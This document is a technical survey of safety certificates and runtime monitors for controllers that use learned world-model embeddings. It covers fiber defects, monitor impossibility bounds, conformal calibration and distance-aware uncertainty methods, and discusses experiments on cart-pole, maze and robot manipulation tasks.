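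Mootz and colleagues replace ℓ·x₂ in the safety function with ℓ·tanh(x₂) to show that the third property is also necessary. tanh(x₂) is close to x₂ when x₂ is small but never exceeds 1, so the hidden coordinate can lower safety by at most ℓ. Then φ(z) = 1 − z − ℓ is a certificate. With ℓ = 0.5, every state with z at or below 0.5 is safe, however large x₂ becomes. The monitor still can't distinguish the two runs, but this no longer matters because both are safe.

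However, this third property depends partly on the scale used to measure safety. Applying tanh to the whole function h would not change which states are safe, but the result could never fall below −1, so the constant φ = −1 would count as a certificate. That certificate would be useless because it would never certify any state as safe. A useful certificate needs at least one fiber in which every reachable state is safe.

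Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, had already defined the set of embeddings that the encoder never assigns to an unsafe state. Their safety theorem applies only if the certified region lies inside this set. The set is empty for the system with the runaway coordinate, so the theorem, though correct, doesn't apply to it. They also note that when an encoder outputs fewer numbers than the state has, its output can approach the target value while the state stays a fixed distance from its target. A shrinking embedding distance therefore doesn't show that a robot is getting closer to where it should be.

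### The transfer bound

When the fiber defect is finite, a safety guarantee for the embedding still implies a weaker one for the physical system. Suppose a filter uses φ as a control barrier function, so that, according to the world model, φ never falls faster than α·φ. Suppose also that the predicted and actual speeds of the embedding never differ by more than γ, and that φ changes by at most L per unit of embedding distance. The model's errors can then make φ fall faster than predicted by at most Lγ, so in reality

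dφ/dt ≥ −α·φ − Lγ

When φ reaches −Lγ/α, the right side is zero, so φ can't fall any further. Lutkus and colleagues proved this lower bound, but it limits only φ and so describes only the embedding.

Mootz and colleagues add the step from φ to true safety. They require that φ(z) never exceed the true safety of the reference state in each fiber, which the designer has to ensure. The actual state can be less safe than the reference by at most D(z). Therefore

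h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D̄)

where D̄ is the largest fiber defect. For example, if L = 0.5, γ = 0.4, α = 4 and D̄ = 0.2, the model error contributes 0.05 and the fiber defect 0.2, so true safety never falls below −0.25.

A negative limit still permits failure. To guarantee against failure, the designer has to make the filter enforce φ − 0.25 instead of φ and check that it can still satisfy its condition with the stricter function. If the two margins together exceed the highest value of φ, no region is left to certify. A better world model reduces only the model-error margin. In the two-coordinate system, that margin was already zero, but the fiber defect was infinite.

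### Hidden dynamics that die out

If the hidden coordinate returns toward zero by itself, old disturbances fade and the defect stays finite. Mootz and colleagues show this with the same two-coordinate system, with b = 1, ℓ = 0.5 and no control input. The embedding stays at 0.5, and the hidden coordinate starts somewhere between −0.5 and 0.8. The visible coordinate keeps pushing the hidden one toward 0.5/a. The function φ = 1 − z equals 0.5 throughout, but their formula gives very different results for different values of a:

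| Decay rate a | Upper limit of hidden coordinate | Fiber defect | Guaranteed safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0 or less | None | Infinite | None |

Stable hidden dynamics are not necessarily safe. At a = 0.25, the hidden coordinate settles at a value where the system has already failed.

More generally, suppose the hidden part of the state starts within V₀ of zero, returns toward zero at a rate of at least a, and receives a push of at most κ from the visible part. It then stays within V₀ + κ/a of zero, so two states in one fiber are at most twice that far apart. If safety changes by at most L_V per unit of distance within a fiber, the defect is at most 2L_V(V₀ + κ/a). For the first row of the table, this formula gives 1.425, more than three times the true defect of 0.4. The formula is useful for proving that a defect is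 finite, but a designer who relied on it here would find no safe region.

Mootz and colleagues come close to a complete answer for linear systems. A linear system is detectable through an encoder if every mode of motion that never appears in the embedding dies out on its own. Toso and colleagues showed that a controller needs this property to stabilize the system from embeddings. A safety certificate needs only a weaker condition, that safety doesn't depend on any hidden mode that grows forever. If this condition holds, every properly calibrated φ gives a guarantee with a finite margin, and if it fails, no continuous certificate exists. The result assumes that the visible part of the state stays bounded and that no hidden mode is exactly on the border between growing and dying out.

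The controller can't correct for a hidden mode. Two states that differ only in that mode produce the same embeddings, so the controller takes the same actions in both, and the difference between them develops as it would without a controller. This is true even if the controller remembers all past embeddings. An engineer who knows the system's equations can therefore check the condition before training any policy.

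### A cart that leaves the track

Mootz and colleagues simulated a cart balancing a pole on a track that extends 2 meters to either side of the center. They defined safety as 1 − |p|/2, where p is the cart's position. Their encoder kept only the pole's angle and its rate of change. On a frictionless track, the pole's motion depends on these two numbers and the force on the cart, but not on the cart's position or speed. A world model can therefore predict the embedding perfectly without information about the cart's position or speed.

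Two runs started with the pole tilted by 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees. In one run the cart started at rest in the center. In the other it started 1.5 meters from the center and was moving outward at half a meter per second. The embeddings, actions and prediction errors were the same in both runs at every moment. The cart that started off-center ran off the nearer end of the track after 1.8 seconds, and the cart that started in the center ran off the opposite end after 9.0 seconds.

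Both carts received the same forces, so the gap between them grew at a steady half a meter per second. When the second cart left the track, the gap was 2.4 meters, so the first cart was only 0.4 meters from the center. An embedding-based alarm that went off just in time to stop the second cart would have interrupted the first more than 7 seconds before it left the track.

The cart's position neither grows nor dies out by itself, so this is a borderline case that the linear theorem excludes, but a direct argument still works. If the pole is upright and the cart is moving, the embedding stays at zero and the controller does nothing, while the cart can be any distance from the center. On a real track, friction would let the cart's speed affect the pole slightly, and a monitor might detect that. The cart's position would stay hidden because the pole moves the same way everywhere on a level track.

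### When the difference is only partly hidden

In practice, two situations often produce slightly different information. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a version of the impossibility result that covers such cases. Suppose an action is safe in state A and unsafe in state B. Let α be the probability that a monitor approves the action in B, and β the probability that it refuses the action in A. Let δ measure how well the available information distinguishes the two states, from 0 if it is equally likely in both to 1 if it never overlaps. Formally, δ is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event in the two states. Then

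α + β + δ ≥ 1

The result follows because the monitor approves the action with probability 1 − β in A and α in B, and by definition these probabilities differ by at most δ. If the monitor sees the same information in both states (δ = 0) and approves the unsafe action only 1% of the time, it must refuse the safe one at least 99% of the time. With δ = 0.3, it must still refuse the safe action at least 69% of the time.

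Collecting more data helps slowly. For readings that depend linearly on the state and have bell-curve noise, Wan and colleagues show that δ after m readings is at most √m/2 times the difference between the two states' readings, measured in units of noise. If that difference is 0.01, reaching a δ of 0.5 takes at least 10,000 readings.

A robot experiment shows the tradeoff. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The safety rule was not to spill rice, which the camera could detect only once it had happened. They set each system's alarm threshold so that it would let about 12% of spills through, and then ran 50 trials with each kind of bottle:

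| Sensors | Poured from full bottle | Poured from empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch sensor | 14% | 60% |

Both systems were equally safe, but the camera-only system also refused to tilt most of the empty bottles. Its α + β is 0.14 + 0.82 = 0.96, which is consistent with its having almost no information about whether the bottle was full. For the system with both a camera and a touch sensor, the sum is 0.54, so δ must have been about 0.46 or more.

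### What carries over to an agent that asks for help

Unlike these monitors, an ask-for-help agent can consult a mentor who sees the actual situation. The mentor's answers are information that the embeddings don't contain, so the impossibility proof doesn't cover an agent that keeps asking. But the agent decides when to ask using a familiarity check based only on embeddings, and in the two-coordinate system the embedding never changes. Suppose the agent asks at the first step, when the hidden coordinate is still so small that the mentor tells it to do nothing. Every later situation is then at distance zero from the stored one, so as long as the default learner proposes doing nothing, the agent does nothing without asking again while safety collapses.

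The default learner also asks questions at random, but these may come too late. With the settings that Plaut and colleagues choose for a one-dimensional embedding, the agent has a 1% chance of asking a random question at each step in a run of 10⁸ steps. If a step takes a tenth of a second, the unsafe run above fails after 53 steps, and there is a 59% chance that the agent has asked no random question by then. In a run of 10¹² steps, the chance of asking at each step falls to 0.1%, and the chance that the agent has asked none before the failure rises to 95%. Even when the agent asks a random question in a situation that counts as familiar, it still takes the proposed action and uses the answer only to correct its learner.

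As in the earlier example of two corridors, the correction doesn't help a learner that sees only the embedding. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) describes how a student whose teacher has extra information learns only the average of the teacher's actions.

For an ask-for-help agent, a difference that the embedding hides can be fatal even if it never grows. The holes in the corridors never move or change. The agent's measure of safety is a probability, so its fiber defect can't be infinite, but a defect of 1 already means that the same embedding covers both certain survival and certain catastrophe. In their follow-up paper, Mootz and colleagues note that with yes-or-no safety labels, the defect is 1 whenever any fiber contains both safe and unsafe states, so it can't show which of two flawed encoders is worse.

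### Ways around the problem

An embedding may retain a little of the hidden variable. If c is 0.01 in the two-coordinate system, a monitor can still compute x₂ from the embedding's movement, but it has to divide by 0.01, so an error of 0.001 in the measured speed becomes an error of 0.1 in x₂. Mootz and colleagues leave open how long this recovery would take with a learned encoder and how sensitive it would be to noise.

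Embedding distance doesn't perform this calculation. Two runs whose hidden coordinates differ by 1 would at first move apart in the embedding by only 0.01 per second, so a monitor with a familiarity threshold of 0.1 would treat them as the same. The agent could compare short sequences of embeddings and magnify the relevant differences, but its designer would have to know which ones those are. Even then, as *From Privileged Control to Deployable Adaptation* (2026) notes, a sequence helps only if the hidden condition changes what the agent observes over time.

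Designers can also add a second encoder trained on safety labels. If the image never contained the missing information, they can add another sensor instead. Kim and colleagues tested an extra sensor on a robot that held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72°C. When the robot's safety filter used only an ordinary camera, the robot failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. When the filter also used an infrared camera, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

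A third filter used only the ordinary camera while running, but its world model was also trained to predict the infrared images. It too lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although its encoder captured only about 15% of the information needed to tell whether the wax was overheating, compared with 85% for the filter with both cameras. It lifted the pan at widely varying temperatures, often earlier than necessary, so it evidently had not learned to judge the temperature. Kim and colleagues think it had learned that lifting the pan makes overheating less likely than leaving it in place.

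This doesn't contradict the inequality of Wan and colleagues, which applies only to actions that are safe in one state and unsafe in the other. Lifting the pan is safe whether the wax is hot or cool, so the robot can do it without knowing the temperature. Wan and colleagues list two other options that don't require telling the states apart: proving in advance that the dangerous state can't occur, and handing control to a fallback that is known to be safe. In the corridor example, neither steering direction is safe in both corridors, so the robot would need such a fallback, and its designer would have to know that the corridors share an embedding.

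## Can lost distinctions be measured and restored before a system is used?

A designer with recordings of a robot at work can check whether safe and dangerous situations have similar embeddings, because the recordings show what happened after each action. But the fiber defect is hard to compute from recordings. It depends on the true state of the system, and with an image encoder no two recorded steps have exactly the same embedding, so no two share a fiber.

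### Counting the overlap

In their November 2026 paper, Mootz and colleagues get around this by grouping similar embeddings. They divide the embedding space into regions and the possible actions into bins, and call each combination of a region and a bin a cell. Every recorded transition (a situation, an action and its outcome) falls into one cell. A transition with an unsafe outcome is a hazard, and an encoder's overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains at least one hazard.

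Suppose the recordings contain 100 safe transitions and 10 hazards:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 5 |

Cells B and C contain 50 safe transitions alongside hazards, so the overlap is 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse everything in B, C and D to exclude every hazard, so it also refuses those 50 safe transitions.

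In general, let cell j contain aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards. A filter that accepts no recorded hazard must refuse every cell with bⱼ ≥ 1, so the number of safe transitions it refuses is at least the sum of aⱼ over those cells. Dividing that sum by the total number of safe transitions gives the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches this minimum.

The overlap depends on the size of the cells. If one cell covers everything, a single hazard makes the overlap 100%, and if every transition has its own cell, the overlap is zero, so the measure is useful only for comparing encoders at the same resolution. A trained classifier can tell transitions apart within a cell, so it may refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests. An ask-for-help agent is more like the cell-by-cell filter, because it treats a proposed action as familiar anywhere within the threshold distance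 of a stored case with that action.

### A hidden block in a maze

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare encoders in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner pushes a ball toward a goal. In each episode, a block stands in one of the maze's seven free squares. The encoders receive camera images and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images contain information about the block. An action consists of five pushes and counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. In 3,000 episodes of random actions, about 17% of the actions were hazards.

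The researchers compared three designs:

- The planner's encoder belongs to a world model trained without safety labels. It outputs 192 numbers.
- The jointly trained encoder has the same structure, but its training loss also includes the error in predicting whether an action is a hazard.
- The safety encoder is a separate, smaller network that learns only from safety information and outputs 20 numbers. The planner continues to use its own encoder.

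For each design, they trained a classifier on the embeddings and turned it into a filter meant to accept at most 2% of hazards.

They also built 600 scene pairs to test whether each encoder kept information about the block. Both scenes in a pair have the same ball position, velocity and action, but the block is in a different square in each, so the action is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates a pair if it refuses the action in the hazard scene and accepts it in the safe one. The relative distance below is the median distance between the two scenes in a pair, divided by the median distance between hazard scenes from different pairs.

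| | Planner's encoder | Jointly trained encoder | Safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Relative distance within pairs | 1.2×10⁻⁵ | 0.011 | 0.88 |
| Pairs in a single cell | 100% | 98% | 9% |
| Pairs separated by the filter | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
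| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The planner's encoder kept almost no information about the block. Its training included inverse dynamics, which helps preserve information about what the robot's actions can change, but the ball cannot move the block. The filter made the same decision in both scenes of every pair. In 484 pairs it rejected an action that was safe in one scene, and in 116 it accepted an action that was hazardous in one scene.

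These distances would matter even more to an ask-for-help agent. Suppose it measured distance in units of the typical distance between hazard scenes and kept the guarantee's familiarity threshold, T^(−1/(n+1)). The threshold would be smaller than the median distance within a pair for runs of at least 15 steps with the safety encoder, about 10³⁷⁸ steps with the jointly trained encoder, and about 10⁹⁵⁰ steps with the planner's encoder.

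The experiment does not isolate the effect of safety labels. The safety encoder also had a different network structure, and it learned to predict both the labels and a braking time. The jointly trained encoder learned from the same labels but still lost nearly all information about the block, so adding labels to a training loss doesn't guarantee that an encoder keeps the information the labels depend on. The researchers trained each of the other two encoders only once, in a single environment.

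The safety encoder's main advantage was that its filter reduced contacts without reducing the share of goals the planner reached. The planner reached 72% of the reachable goals both with this filter and with no filter, but the share of all episodes ending in contact with a wall or the block fell from 48% to about 7% with the filter. The filters on the planner's encoder and the jointly trained encoder reduced contacts further, to about 4% and 1%, but largely by stopping the ball. In 61% and 68% of the episodes with a reachable goal, the ball neither reached the goal nor touched anything.

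### How a filter can miss the block and still meet its error limit

The filter on the planner's encoder accepted 15.3% of block hazards but only 1.8% of all hazards, which was within its 2% limit. Mootz and colleagues set this limit using conformal calibration, which works as follows:

1. A classifier gives every proposed action a danger score.
2. The designer takes n recorded hazards that played no part in training and sorts their scores from lowest to highest.
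3. To accept at most a share δ of hazards, the designer multiplies δ by n + 1, rounds down to get a whole number k, and uses the k-th lowest score as the threshold.
4. The filter refuses every action whose score is at or above the threshold.

With 598 recorded hazards and a limit of 2%, k is 11. If a new hazard comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the combined ranking. The filter accepts the new hazard only if its score is among the 11 lowest, which happens with probability 11/599, or about 1.8%.

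This reasoning holds for any classifier, even a poor one. If a classifier gives many hazards low scores, calibration lowers the threshold and the filter blocks more safe actions. Kim and colleagues calibrated their rice-pouring robot in this way on 50 recorded spills. With a touch sensor, the robot could go ahead if the predicted chance of failure was below 24%. With only a camera, the threshold had to be 2%, because the system had rated many of the spills as unlikely.

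The limit applies to the average over all hazards, so it allows a high error rate on an uncommon kind. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 hazards involve the block and the other 900 involve walls. A filter that accepts 15 block hazards and 3 wall hazards accepts 1.8% of all hazards but 15% of those involving the block. Wall hazards are fairly easy to recognize because the encoders receive the ball's position and velocity, so the average can be low even when the filter often accepts block hazards.

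*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the same problem for groups in general. The method can systematically make too many errors in one group and too few in another. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) points out that exact guarantees for each individual case are impossible without assumptions about the data. A designer can calibrate separately for a large group chosen in advance, such as block hazards. But the designer must know that the group matters, and a filter whose embedding leaves out the block would have to refuse still more safe actions to meet the limit.

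The limit also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives a formula for how much the error rate varies between sets. According to that formula, a filter calibrated on a single set of 598 hazards will, with 95% probability, accept between about 0.9% and 3.1% of new hazards.

A more basic difficulty in calibrating for catastrophes is the number of recorded hazards it takes. For k to be at least 1, the designer needs at least 1/δ − 1 of them, which is 49 for a limit of 2% but 999,999 for a limit of one in a million. Nobody can collect that many real catastrophes, so most would have to come from a simulator or from milder failures. The argument about rankings then holds only if real catastrophes receive scores similar to those of the substitutes. Even in the maze, Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions, so the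 limit doesn't strictly cover the actions the planner proposes.

Designers can also calibrate a distance directly. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) does this with the distance to the nearest state that a person has labeled unsafe. With 99 such states and a target of 95%, the method detects 95% to 97% of new unsafe states on average. But it only sets the threshold for this distance and does not change the embeddings.

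### Training an encoder on safety labels

Changing the encoder can restore a lost distinction, but changing the threshold cannot. In their October 2026 paper, Mootz and colleagues also trained small encoders for their simulated cart and pole. Each encoder compressed four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turning) into two. As before, safety depended only on the cart's distance from the center of the track.

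The plain version of the training loss had two parts, one for predicting how the embedding would move and one for imitating an expert controller. The other version added a third part, called a safety readout:

10 · (Rz − p)²

Here z is the embedding, p is the cart's position, and R is a set of weights fitted during training. The loss is lower when the cart's position can be calculated from the embedding. Imitation alone doesn't require this, because the expert's force is a weighted sum of all four numbers. The expert can apply the same force to a cart far from the center as to one at the center if the other three numbers offset the difference in position.

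The researchers trained 30 encoders of each kind from different random starting points. They estimated the fiber defect by looking for visited states with nearby embeddings but very different safety, and by searching along the fibers for less safe states.

| | Plain training | With safety readout |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the cart's position | 13.9 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
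| Average estimated world model error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Encoders with a region where the bound allows a guarantee | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

In the plain encoders' worst pairs, the embeddings were less than 0.05 apart, although one cart was near the center of the track and the other was about 1.5 meters away, half a meter from the end. The readout greatly reduced such confusion without making the encoders worse at imitating the expert. The world model error did not reflect this improvement and was larger on average for the encoders with the readout.

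The last row excludes one plain encoder whose controller drove the cart off the track. The other 59 controllers kept it on the track, so the readout mainly changed how much the transfer bound could show about safety. The count of 29 also depends on the rate α the designers choose for the barrier. At α = 1 instead of 4, only 3 of the 30 encoders with the readout had such a region. These encoders received the true state instead of images. Also, an estimate from visited states cannot rule out a dangerous state that was never visited.

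Labels can also help without retraining the encoder, if the information survives somewhere in the network. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) uses a world model that summarizes each image in one embedding and learns without safety labels. It also keeps the encoder's outputs for small image patches, and a separate decoder uses them to identify unsafe regions. *ReAP* (2026) trains an additional network on a frozen image encoder's features to recognize failures. This network's output separates successful from failed robot runs better than the frozen features do.

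*FARM* (2026) shows that a frozen world model's internal states can already contain a good deal of information about failures. A small classifier, the only part trained on failure labels, ranked a random failed run above a random successful one 63% of the time with labels from one task and 85% with labels from all seven, averaged over the seven tasks. Labels from a single task were therefore of limited help with failures in the others. An ask-for-help agent would benefit from these methods only if it measured distance in the output of the newly trained part, because the training does not change distances in the frozen embedding.

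### Measuring information about danger

Before repairing an encoder, a designer may want to know whether its embeddings contain any information about danger. Kim and colleagues estimate this by training a simple linear classifier to predict, from the frozen encoder's embedding, how likely it is that the current state is unsafe. They then calculate

(H(Y) − C) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of the safety label Y, which measures how uncertain the label is before seeing the embedding. C is the classifier's average logarithmic loss, which measures the uncertainty that remains afterward. If half of the states are unsafe, H(Y) is 1 bit. A classifier that always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.15 bits, so the score is 0.85. A score of 1 would mean that the embedding removes all uncertainty. The score is a lower estimate of the mutual information, since a better classifier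 might extract more.

In the wax-heating task, the score was 0.22 for the ordinary camera and 0.80 for the infrared camera. The gap in ordinary accuracy was much smaller (87% and 97%) because most of the images showed safe wax, so a classifier could do well by usually predicting "safe".

A high score shows only that the embedding can be used to tell whether the robot has already failed. In the rice task, the camera's embeddings scored 0.96, because spilled rice is easy to see. Yet when the robot poured from a full bottle, the camera-only system put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest a second test: having the world model predict 16 steps ahead and comparing its safety predictions with what happened. Overall, the rice models with and without a touch sensor did almost equally well, but when their predictions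 differed, the model with the touch sensor was right about 75% of the time.

An embedding's success at predicting future failures can be misleading, because information that is easier to observe may predict them just as well. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) trained a classifier on the internal representation of a self-driving planner to predict when its planned route would be wrong. The classifier ranked a random failure above a random success 87% of the time. A classifier that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned route did so 92% of the time, and adding the internal representation brought no clear improvement. They recommend comparing every monitor that uses internal representations with one that uses only visible information.

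In the maze, a filter that used the planner's embedding refused 30% of safe actions, compared with 56% for a filter that used only the visible information, the ball's position and velocity. An embedding can evidently improve hazard prediction overall and still omit one hazard. Scene pairs reveal such an omission because only the block can explain a difference between the two embeddings. Comparing the pairs also measures distance directly, whereas a classifier can rely on a difference too small to affect the distance.

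### Withholding a feature from training

Another approach tests whether an encoder separates feature values missing from its training data from those it was trained on. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) proposes such a test for a camera system that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway. The designer picks a known feature, such as the aircraft's distance from the center line, and removes the images with the lowest and highest 10% of values. After retraining the network on the rest, the designer finds an interval that contains 98% of the training images' values in the corresponding coordinate of the embedding. The test allows at most 2% of the withheld images to have values inside that interval.

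An encoder that recorded the distance exactly would pass, because every withheld value lies outside the training range. If the encoder mapped unusual distances onto ordinary ones, most withheld images would fall inside the interval, revealing feature collapse. The test requires a measured value of the feature for every image, and it examines a retrained encoder instead of the one that will be used. It also covers only the features the designer chooses.

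Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that if an encoder keeps only what its training task requires, and the task is independent of a label, the embedding contains no information about that label. Actual training rarely discards so much, so they tested how close it comes. They removed a random quarter of the categories from collections of photographs, trained on the rest, and measured how often a detector would rate a random image from the removed categories as less familiar than a random image from the remaining ones, where guessing would give 50%.

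| Withheld categories | Classifier trained with labels | Nearest-neighbor distance, trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 71% | 52% |
| Car models | 69% | 53% |
| Kinds of food | 79% | 61% |

The unlabeled method, which measures familiarity much as an ask-for-help agent would, barely detected new expressions or car models. Standard tests can miss this weakness because they often take the unfamiliar images from a different collection, where many other differences make them easier to detect. The classifier trained with labels did better but was still far from reliable. It used its own confidence instead of distance, so labels may not explain the whole gap. But it had no labels for the withheld categories, so learning to tell some expressions apart apparently helped it detect others.

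### Someone has to recognize the danger

All these tests depend on someone knowing what is dangerous, but they require different knowledge. To build the scene pairs, Mootz and colleagues had to think of moving the block. In CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right during training, a designer would also have had to think of moving the coin. Measuring the overlap requires less foresight, because the simulator can record every collision without anyone knowing its cause. A high overlap can then show a designer that something is missing, but not what it is. But if the recorded mazes had contained no blocks, a low overlap would not have shown whether the encoder could represent one.

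AI safety testing in general gives little attention to unforeseen dangers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sorted 210 benchmarks by the kind of risk they cover and found that 170 test for known and well-understood risks and only 2 address entirely unforeseen ones.

Comparing two encoders reduces the need for foresight. *Eyes Wide Shut?* used no hazard labels to find pairs of photographs that CLIP confuses but DINOv2 tells apart. A designer could use the same method to look for pairs that a robot's encoder confuses. Someone would still have to decide which differences are dangerous, and the search cannot find a difference that both encoders have lost.

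For an ask-for-help agent, the mentor could supply much of this judgment. A designer could count how often the mentor acted differently in recorded situations that share a cell. Local generalization depends on these differences, and the mentor would not have to explain them or label any hazards. The count would overstate the danger because it would include harmless differences. It would also miss any pair of situations where the mentor's action was recorded for only one.

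## Do distance-aware uncertainty methods keep dangerous situations apart?

Repairing an encoder with safety labels requires someone to recognize the danger first. Distance-aware uncertainty methods seem to avoid this requirement. They limit how much an encoder can shrink the difference between any two inputs, so it should preserve dangerous differences, including ones nobody has thought of. Researchers developed these methods to help classifiers detect unfamiliar inputs, which an agent that asks for help also needs to do.

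### Two limits on distortion

The definition comes from Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*. They call a classifier distance-aware if some measure u of its uncertainty depends on how far an input x is from the training data:

u(x) = v(d(x, training data))

Here v is a function that rises with distance. They justify this property by considering the worst case. The training data contain no information about the correct labels far away, so if those labels could be anything, the safest prediction there gives every class the same probability. A classifier can follow this rule only if it can measure how far an input is from the training data. An ask-for-help agent would use the same distance to decide when to ask.

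Liu and colleagues' definition of d doesn't fully suit such an agent because it uses the average distance to the training data, not the distance to the nearest example. If half the examples are at 0 on a line and half are at 10, a new point at 5 has an average distance of 5, but so does a new point at 0, which matches half the data exactly. Their method gives nearby examples much more weight, so the problem is mainly in the definition.

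For a neural network to be distance-aware, its last layer must respond to distances between embeddings, and those distances must reflect distances between inputs. Liu and colleagues express the second requirement with the bi-Lipschitz inequality. For an encoder E and some fixed numbers 0 < m ≤ M, every pair of inputs must satisfy

m · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ M · d(x, x′)

The left side prevents feature collapse, because two different inputs can never have the same embedding. The right side prevents a trivial change, such as a little camera noise, from moving the embedding far.

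If local generalization holds for the input distance d with constant L, it holds for the embedding distance with constant L/m. The ask-for-help guarantee then depends on how large m is and on whether local generalization holds for d.

### Why a residual block preserves distance

Many modern networks consist of residual blocks. Such a block computes f(x) = x + g(x), so it adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Suppose the correction g has a Lipschitz constant c below 1. For two inputs x and y, the outputs differ by

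f(x) − f(y) = (x − y) + (g(x) − g(y))

The second part is at most c‖x − y‖ long. If it points the same way as x − y, it lengthens the difference by at most that much, and if it points the opposite way, it shortens it by at most that much. Therefore

(1 − c)‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − y‖

Both limits are exact, since g(x) = cx reaches the upper one and g(x) = −cx the lower one. (An appendix to Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, prints the lower factor as 1/(1 + c), which is too high.) When blocks follow one another, their factors multiply. For ten blocks:

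| Lipschitz constant c of each correction | Smallest possible factor | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 613 |

With c = 0.1, inputs that are 1 apart have embeddings between 0.35 and 2.6 apart. With c = 0.9, the inequality still holds but excludes almost nothing. Computers usually store embeddings to about seven significant digits, so two embeddings that differ by one part in 10¹⁰ would be identical in practice.

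These are worst cases, and a trained network may not come close to them, but a guarantee has to cover them. In Plaut and colleagues' bound, a shrinking factor of m multiplies the required run length by (1/m)^(2n+2), where n is the number of coordinates. With one coordinate, ten blocks multiply the run length by about 68 if c = 0.1 and by 10⁴⁰ if c = 0.9.

Small values of c also limit what the network can learn, because each block can change its input only slightly. Smith and colleagues report that earlier work on these methods typically set the limit between 3 and 6. Once c reaches 1, the lower factor 1 − c is no longer positive, so the guarantee no longer holds. With c = 1, for instance, the correction g(x) = −x makes the block map every input to zero.

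### Three methods

The earliest of the three main methods is DUQ (Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification), from the paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues that introduced the term "feature collapse". It works as follows:

1. The encoder turns an image into an embedding.
2. For each class c, the network multiplies the embedding by a matrix of learned weights W_c and measures the distance to a stored point e_c, the class's centroid.
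3. It converts the distance to a score K_c between 0 and 1, where n is the length of the centroid and σ sets the scale: K_c = exp(−‖W_c E(x) − e_c‖² / 2nσ²).
4. The class with the highest score is the prediction. If even the highest score is low, the image is far from every centroid and DUQ treats it as unfamiliar.

During training, each centroid follows a slowly moving average of its class's embeddings. To keep the encoder sensitive to its input, van Amersfoort and colleagues add a gradient penalty to the loss:

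λ · (‖∇ₓ ΣK_c‖² − 1)²

The penalty is based on how steeply the sum of the scores changes with the image, and it discourages slopes both above and below 1. In tests on a simple two-dimensional problem, a one-sided penalty that only discouraged steep slopes worked much worse.

They say they can't fully explain why the two-sided penalty helps. The penalty acts on the slope of the sum of the scores, which has one direction at each point, so it has no effect on changes at right angles to that direction. Suppose an input has two numbers and the sum rises by one for each unit of the first number, whatever the second number is. The penalty is then zero even if the network has lost the second number. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so the penalty leaves 3,071 directions unconstrained at each point.

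Liu and colleagues built SNGP (Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process) by changing an ordinary residual network in two ways. The first change, spectral normalization, limits the Lipschitz constant of the corrections. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. At each training step, the algorithm estimates this norm and scales the matrix down if the estimate exceeds a chosen limit. If the estimate is 4 and the limit is 1, for example, it divides every weight by 4.

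The other change replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from similarity to known examples. Two embeddings a distance r apart have similarity exp(−r²/2). With a single, noise-free training example, the model's uncertainty at distance r is 1 − exp(−r²), which is about 0.01 at r = 0.1, 0.63 at r = 1 and 0.9999 at r = 3. Far from all examples, the model gives every class equal probability. Exact calculation is too slow for large datasets, so SNGP approximates it with 1,024 random features.

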